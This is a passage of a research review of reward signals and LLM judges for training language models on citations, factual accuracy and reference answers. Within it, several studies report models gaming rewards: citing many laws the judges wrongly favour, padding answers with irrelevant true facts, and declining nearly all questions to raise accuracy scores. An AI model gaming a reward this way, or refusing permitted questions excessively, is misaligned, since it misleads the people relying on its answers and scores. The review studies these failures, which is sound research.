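Rakhmasari and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on 100 new questions. Citation F1 measures how well an answer's citations match those in the official answer. The last two rows show variants of DPO designed for noisy or uneven data. The paper abbreviates group robust preference optimisation as "GRPO", but this is a different method from the GRPO used in other studies.

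| Training | Judges' score (1–5) | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 0.245 | – | – |
| SFT | 2.28 | 0.181 | 5.1 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.09 | 0.229 | 1.6 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.07 | 0.223 | 1.9 | 223 |
| Group robust preference optimisation | 2.06 | 0.229 | 1.8 | 200 |

The paper recommends the DPO methods as a better trade-off than SFT, but the untrained model had the best citation F1 in this comparison. DPO on law swaps alone scored slightly higher, at 0.251, but the difference is too small to mean much with 100 questions. The experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model and about 70 updates, was too small to rule out that corruption can work, but there is no sign that corruption improved the citations.

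The model probably learned from SFT that good answers contain many citations, but not which law applies. In one example, the SFT model's 415-word answer with seven citations states the opposite of the actual rule, yet the judges scored its citations higher than those of a correct 24-word answer. The paper describes most of the extra citations as fabricated, but F1 can't confirm this because a real, relevant law also counts as wrong if the official answer doesn't mention it.

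Strong models still had a large role, since two 70-billion-parameter models wrote the answers and three others selected the pairs. For citations, it would have been simpler to rank the 70B models' answers directly with the program that calculated F1, much as the methods in the section on factual documents check claims against a source.

### Shortcuts in scoring and in planted errors

Scoring teaches a model which of several plausible responses best fits the judge's understanding of a standard. The model's main shortcut is to imitate whatever the judge mistakes for compliance. The judges in *FinRegQA-EU* gave higher marks to answers with more citations, so a model trained on their scores might learn to cite more laws, relevant or not.

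A model learns something narrower from a planted error, that a particular claim is wrong in a particular place. If the original was correct, no judge has to find the error. But the model may learn to recognise how the error was made instead of why the claim is wrong. Two of the corruptions printed in *FinRegQA-EU* introduce an invented law with the words "This conclusion is further reinforced by", and the laws are dated 2039 and 2070. A model could learn to avoid that phrase, or laws with future dates, without learning anything about regulation.

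*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that search models take this kind of shortcut by learning to recognise AI-written wrong answers by their style. However, *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found a detectable flaw in synthetic training data that trained models did not measurably exploit, so developers need to test whether their models take the shortcut rather than assume they do.

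Length can also reveal the error, because inserting a false sentence makes the rejected answer longer. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) therefore constructs errors mostly by replacing text. Swapping one law or article for another also barely changes the length, but it leaves two almost identical answers, which DPO handles poorly. *DPO-Shift* (2025) explains that when the answers are similar, DPO often lowers the probability of both, which shifts probability to other responses. A model trained to prefer Article 28 over Article 126 might then cite a third article.

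Rejected answers that are too obviously wrong can also fail. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used randomly chosen wrong options from medical exam questions as rejected answers. DPO scored 14 points below SFT with Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 points above it with Llama-3.2-3B, which started with less medical knowledge.

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results for planted errors, using a method that needs no source document. Each model itself inserted errors of fact or logic, or invented details, into good UltraFeedback answers that GPT-4 had selected, and was then trained to avoid them. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over seven measures from 64.3 to 70.2, while training on ordinary UltraFeedback responses raised it to 65.7.

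Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 36.2 to 55.0, while its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 68.5 to 62.9. This version of TruthfulQA is multiple choice and tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true statement than to false ones. The model was trained on a similar task, so the gain doesn't show that it would write fewer false statements in its own answers.

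## Documents that state facts

A developer can look for the errors a model already makes instead of planting errors in a response. A scorer splits a response into claims and checks them against source documents such as encyclopaedia articles or web pages. This is meant to reduce hallucinations, plausible-sounding statements that are false or unsupported.

### From claims to preference pairs

The usual procedure has five steps:

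1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, such as a request for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma.
2. A language model splits each response into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
3. A search program retrieves passages that may bear on each claim.
4. Another model decides whether the passages support the claim.
5. The share of supported claims becomes the response's score. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response.

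The share of claims that the sources support is only one possible score. Suppose response A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and response B makes 24, 18 of them supported. A has the higher share (90% against 75%), but B has more supported claims. F1 in the table combines the share with the number of supported claims divided by a target number, K. That ratio is capped at 1.

| Score | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
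|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| Number of claims supported | 9 | 18 | B |
| F1 with K = 20 | 0.60 | 0.82 | B |
| F1 with K = 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | A |

B contains twice as many supported claims as A, but it also has six unsupported claims to A's one. A reader who wants a full biography might prefer B, while someone asking about a medicine might prefer A. The documents can't be used to determine which response is better, so the ranking depends on the scoring formula the developer chooses.

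The number of claims also depends on how the model splits the text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". One could split this into a claim about each state, and split those further, down to "California exists". Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran the same claim extractor twice and got identical lists for fewer than half of the responses (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026).

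### Wikipedia or the model's own confidence

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) was the first to use this kind of check to make preference pairs for DPO. It used an existing metric, FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and a small Llama model checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article.

They compared this with a score that uses no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random agree, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer still scores well.

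The training data covered 288 well-known people, with ten biographies each, and 150 medical conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. Any two responses to the same prompt became a training pair unless their scores tied. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on new people and conditions. Llama-2-Chat is the developer's own version of the model, trained with human preferences.

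| Model | Biographies: error rate | Biographies: correct claims | Medical: error rate | Medical: correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 22.6% | 21.4 | 38.1% | 9.6 |
| SFT | 31.3% | 13.5 | 37.3% | 10.7 |
| SFT, then DPO on confidence scores | 20.3% | 12.7 | 29.0% | 12.8 |
| SFT, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 12.0% | 19.3 | 19.1% | 13.3 |

The Wikipedia scores worked much better than confidence. They also increased the number of correct claims relative to SFT, so the model did not reduce its error rate just by writing less. The paper's abstract reports a 53% cut in the biography error rate compared with Llama-2-Chat, but the figures in its table give 47%. The abstract and table both give a 50% cut for medical questions.

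Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so they also had people check 25 responses from each of two Llama-1 models. The share of claims the checkers judged correct rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers. But GPT-4 found the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than the SFT model on only 33 of 100 samples, compared with 80 for the confidence-trained model.

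A preferred response can contain false sentences, which DPO then makes more probable. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this with factuality labels for individual sentences. It also tests the trained model with FActScore, in case the model has learned to exploit the labeller used in training.

### Checking claims during online training

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of responses once, but in the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored new responses throughout training. They used VeriScore, the web-based claim checker from the BLEUBERI experiments. The original program was too slow, taking about two minutes per response, but running its steps in parallel cut the time to under five seconds.

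They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, first with SFT and then with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the sources support F of a response's T claims, the reward is:

$$r=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W$$

W is 1 if the original Llama model, acting as judge, prefers the response to one of its own, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, responses A and B from the earlier example score 0.818 and 0.720 if W is 0 for both. If W is 1 only for B, B's score rises to 0.820, so the judge's preference narrowly reverses the choice.

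The table shows averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model to determine the win rate.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO: share and count (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
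| SFT, then GRPO: share and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO: all three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the judge lowered the hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9% without making the responses less helpful by this measure. It was only slightly more accurate than DPO, but its win rate was 16.6 points higher. GRPO on the share alone led DPO by only 5.7 points, so most of that lead came from the judge.

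Without the judge, the model learned to add true statements that did not answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said that Wildes was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Web pages can't show that such facts are irrelevant, so the reward still needed an AI preference judgment, though the judge was only the model's own starting version.

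*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar check to the reasoning. Each sentence earns credit if the evidence implies it, and a correct final answer earns a separate reward.

### Rewarding responses without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the share of supported claims with a stricter but simpler test. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against eight retrieved passages. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so a response with one wrong date gets the same reward as one with ten.

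The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after GRPO or DPO. The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in long answers, or the share of wrong answers to short questions. The last column averages scores on ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Hallucination rate: long answers | Hallucination rate: short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten ability tests |
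|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with a judge of general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with the contradiction test | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Qwen3-4B improved by similar amounts, from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones, while its average ability score fell from 58.7 to 58.2. Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate, which suggests that a judge without sources does not reliably detect false claims.

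The comparison with VeriScore is less fair than it looks. The paper doesn't describe a relevance judge in its VeriScore reward, and the Meta experiments had already shown that helpfulness falls without one. Chen, Asai and colleagues also had a rule to stop training once any ability score fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why abilities held up. They don't explain why, despite this rule, the VeriScore model they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

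Both parts of the contradiction test seem to matter. When the verifier rated whole responses from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles the verifier favoured. Converting VeriScore to a yes-or-no reward, with a cutoff at half the claims supported, also lowered response quality.

### Short answers and refusals

A response with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim is independently true 95% of the time, a response with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no error, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. No source contradicts "I don't know", so that answer always gets the full reward under the contradiction test.

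The penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this. In one of Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented them. Their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the right weight probably depends on the model. That run cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

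Some refusals are useful because they replace wrong answers. Qwen3-8B learned to decline 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and other subjects. The share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, the model was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

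Other rewards have led models to decline too often. Amatya and colleagues examined KnowRL, a method that combines claim checking with rewards of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is 3p − 1, so declining gets a higher reward whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of their training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. Combining a preparatory round of SFT with a lower learning rate prevented this.

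A benchmark score that leaves out refusals can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. In a test of 500 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL's published model correctly answered 5.7% of the questions it attempted, up from 2.0% before training. But it declined 93% of the questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues limited their DPO training to pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, because the more accurate response is often the shorter one. Other methods reward coverage directly. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a rubric of information that a good answer should include, based on the question and, where available, a source document. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts before training, so it doesn't need to search during training. The rubric and the checklist both resemble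 RLVRR's key points, and both require a person or model to decide in advance what an answer should cover.

### Independent reproduction

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five factuality methods, including KnowRL and the Meta method, and tested the resulting models in the same way. None clearly improved on the original model. The Meta method made one small but statistically significant gain on biographies, where F1 rose from 0.325 to 0.342 after irrelevant claims were removed.

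The reproduction is too limited to refute the Meta results. It ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It also left out the contradiction test, so that method still lacks an independent check of this kind.

The reproduction of *FLAME* (2024) is more informative because it used a 70-billion-parameter model, as the original did. *FLAME* ranks responses to factual prompts by the share of supported claims, and responses to other prompts by how well they follow instructions. In the reproduction, it was again more accurate than ordinary DPO (54.2% to 51.6% on biographies). But it won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons with ordinary DPO, whereas the original paper reported 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models because the originals were unpublished, which may explain part of the difference.

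For every method that produced long responses, about two-fifths of those responses contained true but irrelevant claims. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, one model described the Shaolin Temple instead, and the factual part of its reward was still 0.84. Excluding such claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points.

### Missing, misleading and outdated sources

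A scorer that accepts only supported claims treats a true claim as an error if the collection omits it. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article alone. Wikipedia supported about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, and the ranking of the methods changed. Training on Wikipedia scores might therefore teach a model to favour the kinds of facts that encyclopaedias record.

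One solution is to separate missing evidence from contrary evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which measures the accuracy of AI-written encyclopaedia articles, uses a checker that labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The contradiction test makes a similar distinction by penalising only refuted claims. However, an invented detail about an obscure person earns full reward if the sources don't mention it. Even so, the trained models made fewer unsupported claims of all kinds, not just contradicted ones.

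Retrieval can also return the wrong passages. Tian and colleagues largely avoided this by choosing people and conditions with their own Wikipedia pages. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each prompt before training and dropped prompts with fewer than three. If every passage is irrelevant, the contradiction test should give all the responses the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that prompt but isn't penalised for true claims. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues found the pages by searching with the answer already in WildChat, which an OpenAI model had written. The evidence may therefore favour topics in that answer and may not reveal errors on other topics.

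A fact-checking system can find the right passage and still give the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a system that was wrong on 78 of 293 claims. Once the system had found the evidence, its most common error was declining to give a verdict when the evidence was sufficient. Rules meant to prevent unsupported verdicts lowered the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215. For Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked 300 of VeriScore's decisions by hand. On claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it often penalised claims that the evidence supported.

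The documents can be unreliable. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in articles about notable people, about 20% of claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article, and about 27% of the claims checked in the main text had no support in the cited sources. Such claims may still be true, but a scorer that relies on Wikipedia accepts them without that support.

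Live web search helps avoid outdated facts, whereas saved pages and copies of Wikipedia are not updated. The age of the documents does not always matter much. Amatya and colleagues tested the published model from FactAlign, another method, and found a gain of 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. Age would probably matter more for questions about current office-holders or records. Web search does not fully solve the problem, since VeriScore made a mistake about the world's oldest living person in the BLEUBERI experiments.

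### Judging claim by claim or as a whole

Checking a response claim by claim takes longer than judging it as a whole. Chen, Asai and colleagues processed two to four times as many responses in the same time by checking whole responses. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tests which approach is more accurate. Judge models received a question, a reference and a response, and had to label the response as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

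The judges split the response into claims, assessed it as a whole, or split the reference into claims and checked whether the response covered them. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on 400 responses from each of three question sets:

| Method | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the response | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Judge the whole response | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Split the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |

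The wrong answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference, and splitting the response into claims detects them well. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the difficult responses contain only half of the reference's answers. Splitting such a response produces a list of true claims but doesn't identify the missing answers. Scoring by the share of supported claims favours short answers for the same reason. Two other judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite, produced the same order on ASQA.

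These results depend on treating an incomplete answer as only partially supported. Zhang labelled 60 of the responses and considered nine of the incomplete ASQA answers fully supported, because everything in them was correct. By those labels, splitting the response was the most accurate method for all three judges, but it got only one or two more responses right than judging the whole response. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but it shows that the ranking can change with the definition of support.

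For training, splitting the response suits a developer who only wants fewer false claims. Splitting the reference would also reward completeness, but that works only if the reference contains roughly what a good answer should. Splitting a whole Wikipedia article about Yo-Yo Ma would penalise a correct one-sentence answer to a question about where he was born.

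## When the reference is wrong: experiments with swapped answers

Suppose a reference answer wrongly names Rome as the city where countries signed a treaty. BLEU, BERTScore and RLVRR's keyword rules would all favour responses that repeat the error, because the reference is their only information about the treaty. A judge model can also use facts it learned in training, so it might detect the error and score responses against those facts instead of the reference.

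References contain mistakes fairly often, at least when models write them. The MT-Bench benchmark gives judges GPT-4's answers to its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked these answers and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

A judge rarely has a reason to overrule a sound reference. In a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash, *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found one error, in which the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Researchers have to create such conflicts to study them in large numbers.

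### Four combinations of reference and response

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues took about 3,450 questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. A random swap uses an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the same dataset. A plausible swap uses a realistic mistake written by GPT-5. For example, in the answer to a question about what Iceland is made up of, the plausible swap changes "volcanoes" to "glaciers".

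GPT-4o then wrote one response to match the correct reference and another to match the wrong one. Thirteen judges graded both responses against both references. Their prompt defines a correct response as one that contains the important information in the reference and does not contradict it.

One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The correct answer is the tiger Shere Khan, and the random swap is Bing Russell, an actor. The right verdict depends only on whether the response matches the reference:

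| Reference | Response | Right verdict | Verdict from the judge's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |

The study's main measure is the accuracy gap:

$$\text{gap}=\text{ACC}_{\text{correct}}-\text{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}$$

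Each accuracy is the share of the two responses that the judge grades correctly. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0. A judge that uses only its own knowledge gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong, for a gap of 100 points. A judge that rejects any response that conflicts with either the reference or its own knowledge gets only the last row wrong, for a gap of 50 points.

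### Results for science questions

The gaps were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows accuracy there for nine of the judges:

| Judge | Random swaps: correct reference | Random swaps: wrong reference | Plausible swaps: correct reference | Plausible swaps: wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 98.7 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
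| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 93.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

Accuracy fell much less when the swapped answers were plausible. These swaps are a more realistic test because a model or person writing a reference is more likely to confuse volcanoes with glaciers than to name an actor as Mowgli's enemy.

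The separate results for each response show that GPT-4o was not guessing, even though its 49.8% looks like chance. The next table gives the share of responses that judges accepted when the reference was wrong. A judge that followed the reference would accept 0% of the true responses and 100% of those that matched the wrong reference.

| Judge | Random swaps: true response | Random swaps: matching response | Plausible swaps: true response | Plausible swaps: matching response |
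|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 59.2% | 97.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 16.1% | 14.7% | 36.6% | 81.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 25.4% | 94.4% | 5.8% | 97.2% |

With random swaps, GPT-4o usually rejected both responses, apparently because each conflicted with either the reference or its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to grading by its own knowledge. The small reasoning model usually accepted both responses, so it was barely more accurate than the version without reasoning, but it made the opposite kind of error.

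Lee and colleagues write that accuracy dropped substantially for all the judges, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and at most 1.3 with plausible swaps. On PopQA, 11 of the 13 judges lost less than three points with plausible swaps.

They also conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem. This holds for the judges without reasoning, where larger models were often no better. But the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model lost only 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps, compared with 40.0 for the 4-billion-parameter one, and GPT-5 also reasons before it answers. Reasoning may therefore help only if the model is capable enough, although three reasoning judges are too few to establish this.

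### When judges overrule the reference

To test whether the judges made errors because the reference contradicted their own answers, Lee and colleagues took questions a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. GPT-4o, for instance, had given "secularism" where the dataset's answer was "separationism". On NQ-Open, a general-knowledge dataset, the accuracy gap nearly disappeared. The judges could therefore follow a wrong reference when it matched their own answer.

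The result also shows that disagreement alone does not make a judge overrule a reference. In this test, the dataset's correct answer conflicted with the judge's belief, yet the judges graded about as accurately with that reference as with their own. Perhaps they held these mistaken beliefs weakly, or found the correct answer plausible once they saw it. Overruling seems to require a confident belief, an implausible reference, or both.

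Two other comparisons fit this explanation. Swapping in a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, produced larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one, about whom the judge presumably knew less. Gaps were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the accuracy gap in points, so lower is better:

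| Prompt | SciQ: random | SciQ: plausible | PopQA: random | PopQA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason before grading | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason several times and take a vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The standard prompt does not mention that the reference might conflict with the judge's knowledge, so some of the gap could come from unclear instructions. Explicitly telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge removed about 30% of the gap for random swaps on SciQ, but 34 points remained. Asking for reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets but made it much larger for random swaps on SciQ. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o identifies the reference as wrong in its reasoning, gives Shere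 Khan as the right answer and rejects the response that matches the reference.

None of these prompts fully solved the problem for GPT-4o, and the experiment did not include reasoning models. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the reference contradicts the answer the judge would otherwise give, but they did not test this.

### Evidence from later models

Two studies tested models newer than GPT-5, but mainly had them answer questions rather than grade responses. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models passages that agreed or conflicted with the models' beliefs. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate if the passage contradicted its beliefs implausibly than if the passage agreed with them. This was the largest difference among the six models.

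GPT-5.2 also had the opposite problem of being influenced by the passage when told to ignore it. When instructed to answer from memory, it was correct 89.2% of the time with a passage that matched its memory, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

Sun and colleagues infer that stronger models may make more biased judges. This inference seems premature, because GPT-5 followed swapped references better than any other judge in Lee and colleagues' study, and choosing from four answers differs from checking a response against a reference. Sun and colleagues' direct evidence on judging comes from 50 examples graded by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's agreement with a human annotator had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between human annotators.

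In one of those examples, the question was whether someone could treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The response agreed and repeated the passage's recommendation of motor oil and sandpaper. GPT-4o marked it incorrect, which was an error under the test's rules, but a developer training a medical assistant would want the judge to reject that response.

### False references and newer references

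Whether a judge should overrule a reference depends on why the two disagree. If the reference is false and the judge is right, overruling it keeps the model being trained from learning the mistake. But the reference may be newer or more specialised than the judge's knowledge. Suppose a hospital lowers the recommended dose of a drug after the judge's training ends. A judge that overrules the new guideline would reward the old dose, even though the document was used to teach the new one. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives a similar warning about judges that have not seen the latest guidelines.

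A small accuracy gap is desirable only when developers can trust the reference text. When the correct reference was swapped for a plausible false one, GPT-5 accepted 99.8% of the responses that matched the false reference and only 3.6% of the correct responses. Training on those verdicts would teach a model the false answers.

Training on GPT-4o's verdicts on random swaps would do less damage. GPT-4o rejected both responses to at least 71% of the SciQ questions, so under GRPO all the responses to such a question could receive the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from it. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true response more often than the false one, so its verdicts would on balance favour true responses. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts, so these consequences are inferences. Their judges also graded one response at a time, whereas RefEval's judge has to choose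 between two and could not reject both.

Judges are least likely to overrule a wrong reference when its error is plausible, and plausible errors are the most likely kind. With plausible swaps, every judge in the acceptance table was more likely to accept the false response than the true one. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar pattern with long answers about mathematics, reasoning and finance. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with a reference taken from another question, and 0.21 with a reference that a person had subtly altered to be wrong. The judges apparently ignored the irrelevant references but often followed the believable errors.

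Source documents can mislead a judge in the same way. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a plausible but wrong document raised a judge's false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

A judge can't correct an error in a reference about something it doesn't know. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false passages about news events and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer for 42.7% of events from before its training cutoff and 92.0% of later ones. When the passages about later events were true, it answered 86.9% of the questions correctly. The model can therefore take in new facts from documents, but someone else has to check those documents for errors.

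The instructions can shift this balance. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability but also to give it priority, by answering from it or abstaining, the share of false answers about older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

A different prompt warned that passages might mislead and told the models to put their own knowledge first. With it, the five models tested on older events recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers they had lost under the checking prompt. Accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of its original level. A developer could use such a prompt for well-known facts and tell the judge to put the text first for new policies or specialist rules. The experiments with GPT-4o suggest that a judge told to put the text first would do so only part of the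 time.

References can also be true but incomplete, which neither rule handles well. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. For 26 answers that had been marked wrong based on the references but that human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. The paper recommends trusting a match with the reference but looking for independent facts when there is no match.

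### References written by the judge

When no reliable reference is available, a judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 judges in *Do Before You Judge*. With ordinary step-by-step judging, all 11 accepted too many responses, overstating the share of correct ones by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. On MMLU-Pro, judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly graded better when they used their own answers as references. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

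With this method, how well a judge grades is closely tied to how well it answers the questions itself. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading a response to it correctly, after adjusting for whether the response was right. The method raised this correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-405B on MMLU-Pro, and by an average of about 0.35 across all judges and datasets.

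Using its own answer as a reference helps a judge only when that answer is right. In one example, Leo starts with 20 apples, gives half away, buys 12 and uses 5, which leaves him with 17. If the judge forgot that Leo gave some away, it would get 27 and mark a response of 17 as wrong.

A judge that writes its own reference can't use its knowledge to catch a mistake in it, because the mistake comes from that knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested judges with swapped references that matched the judges' beliefs, and found that judges apply such references reliably, even when the references are false. A confidently wrong judge would therefore consistently penalise correct responses.

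To measure how large the effect can be, Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between a correct and an incorrect response, using its own answer as the reference. Its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not.

References written by people improved agreement for all five judges tested, and recovered much of the agreement lost on questions the judges could not answer. With these references, Qwen2.5-7B could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o did without them. For difficult factual questions, paying experts to check the references may therefore improve the training signal more than paying for a stronger judge. The work is not cheap, since each finance question and its reference took about an hour to write and verify.

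## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main training experiments from the earlier sections. A "strong model" here is one that is larger or more capable than the model being trained.

| Case | Text | Who wrote it | Scorer | What a strong model still did | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEUBERI | Reference answers | People and models, about half each | BLEU | Wrote about half the answers | Random rewards gave no meaningful gain |
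| RefAlign | Reference answers | Llama-3.3-70B | BERTScore recall | Wrote the answers and picked the best | Beat SFT on the same answers by 6.4 points (Llama, AlpacaEval) |
| RLVRR | Reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | Keyword and style rules | Wrote the answers, key points and style checks | Highest average on all three main models |
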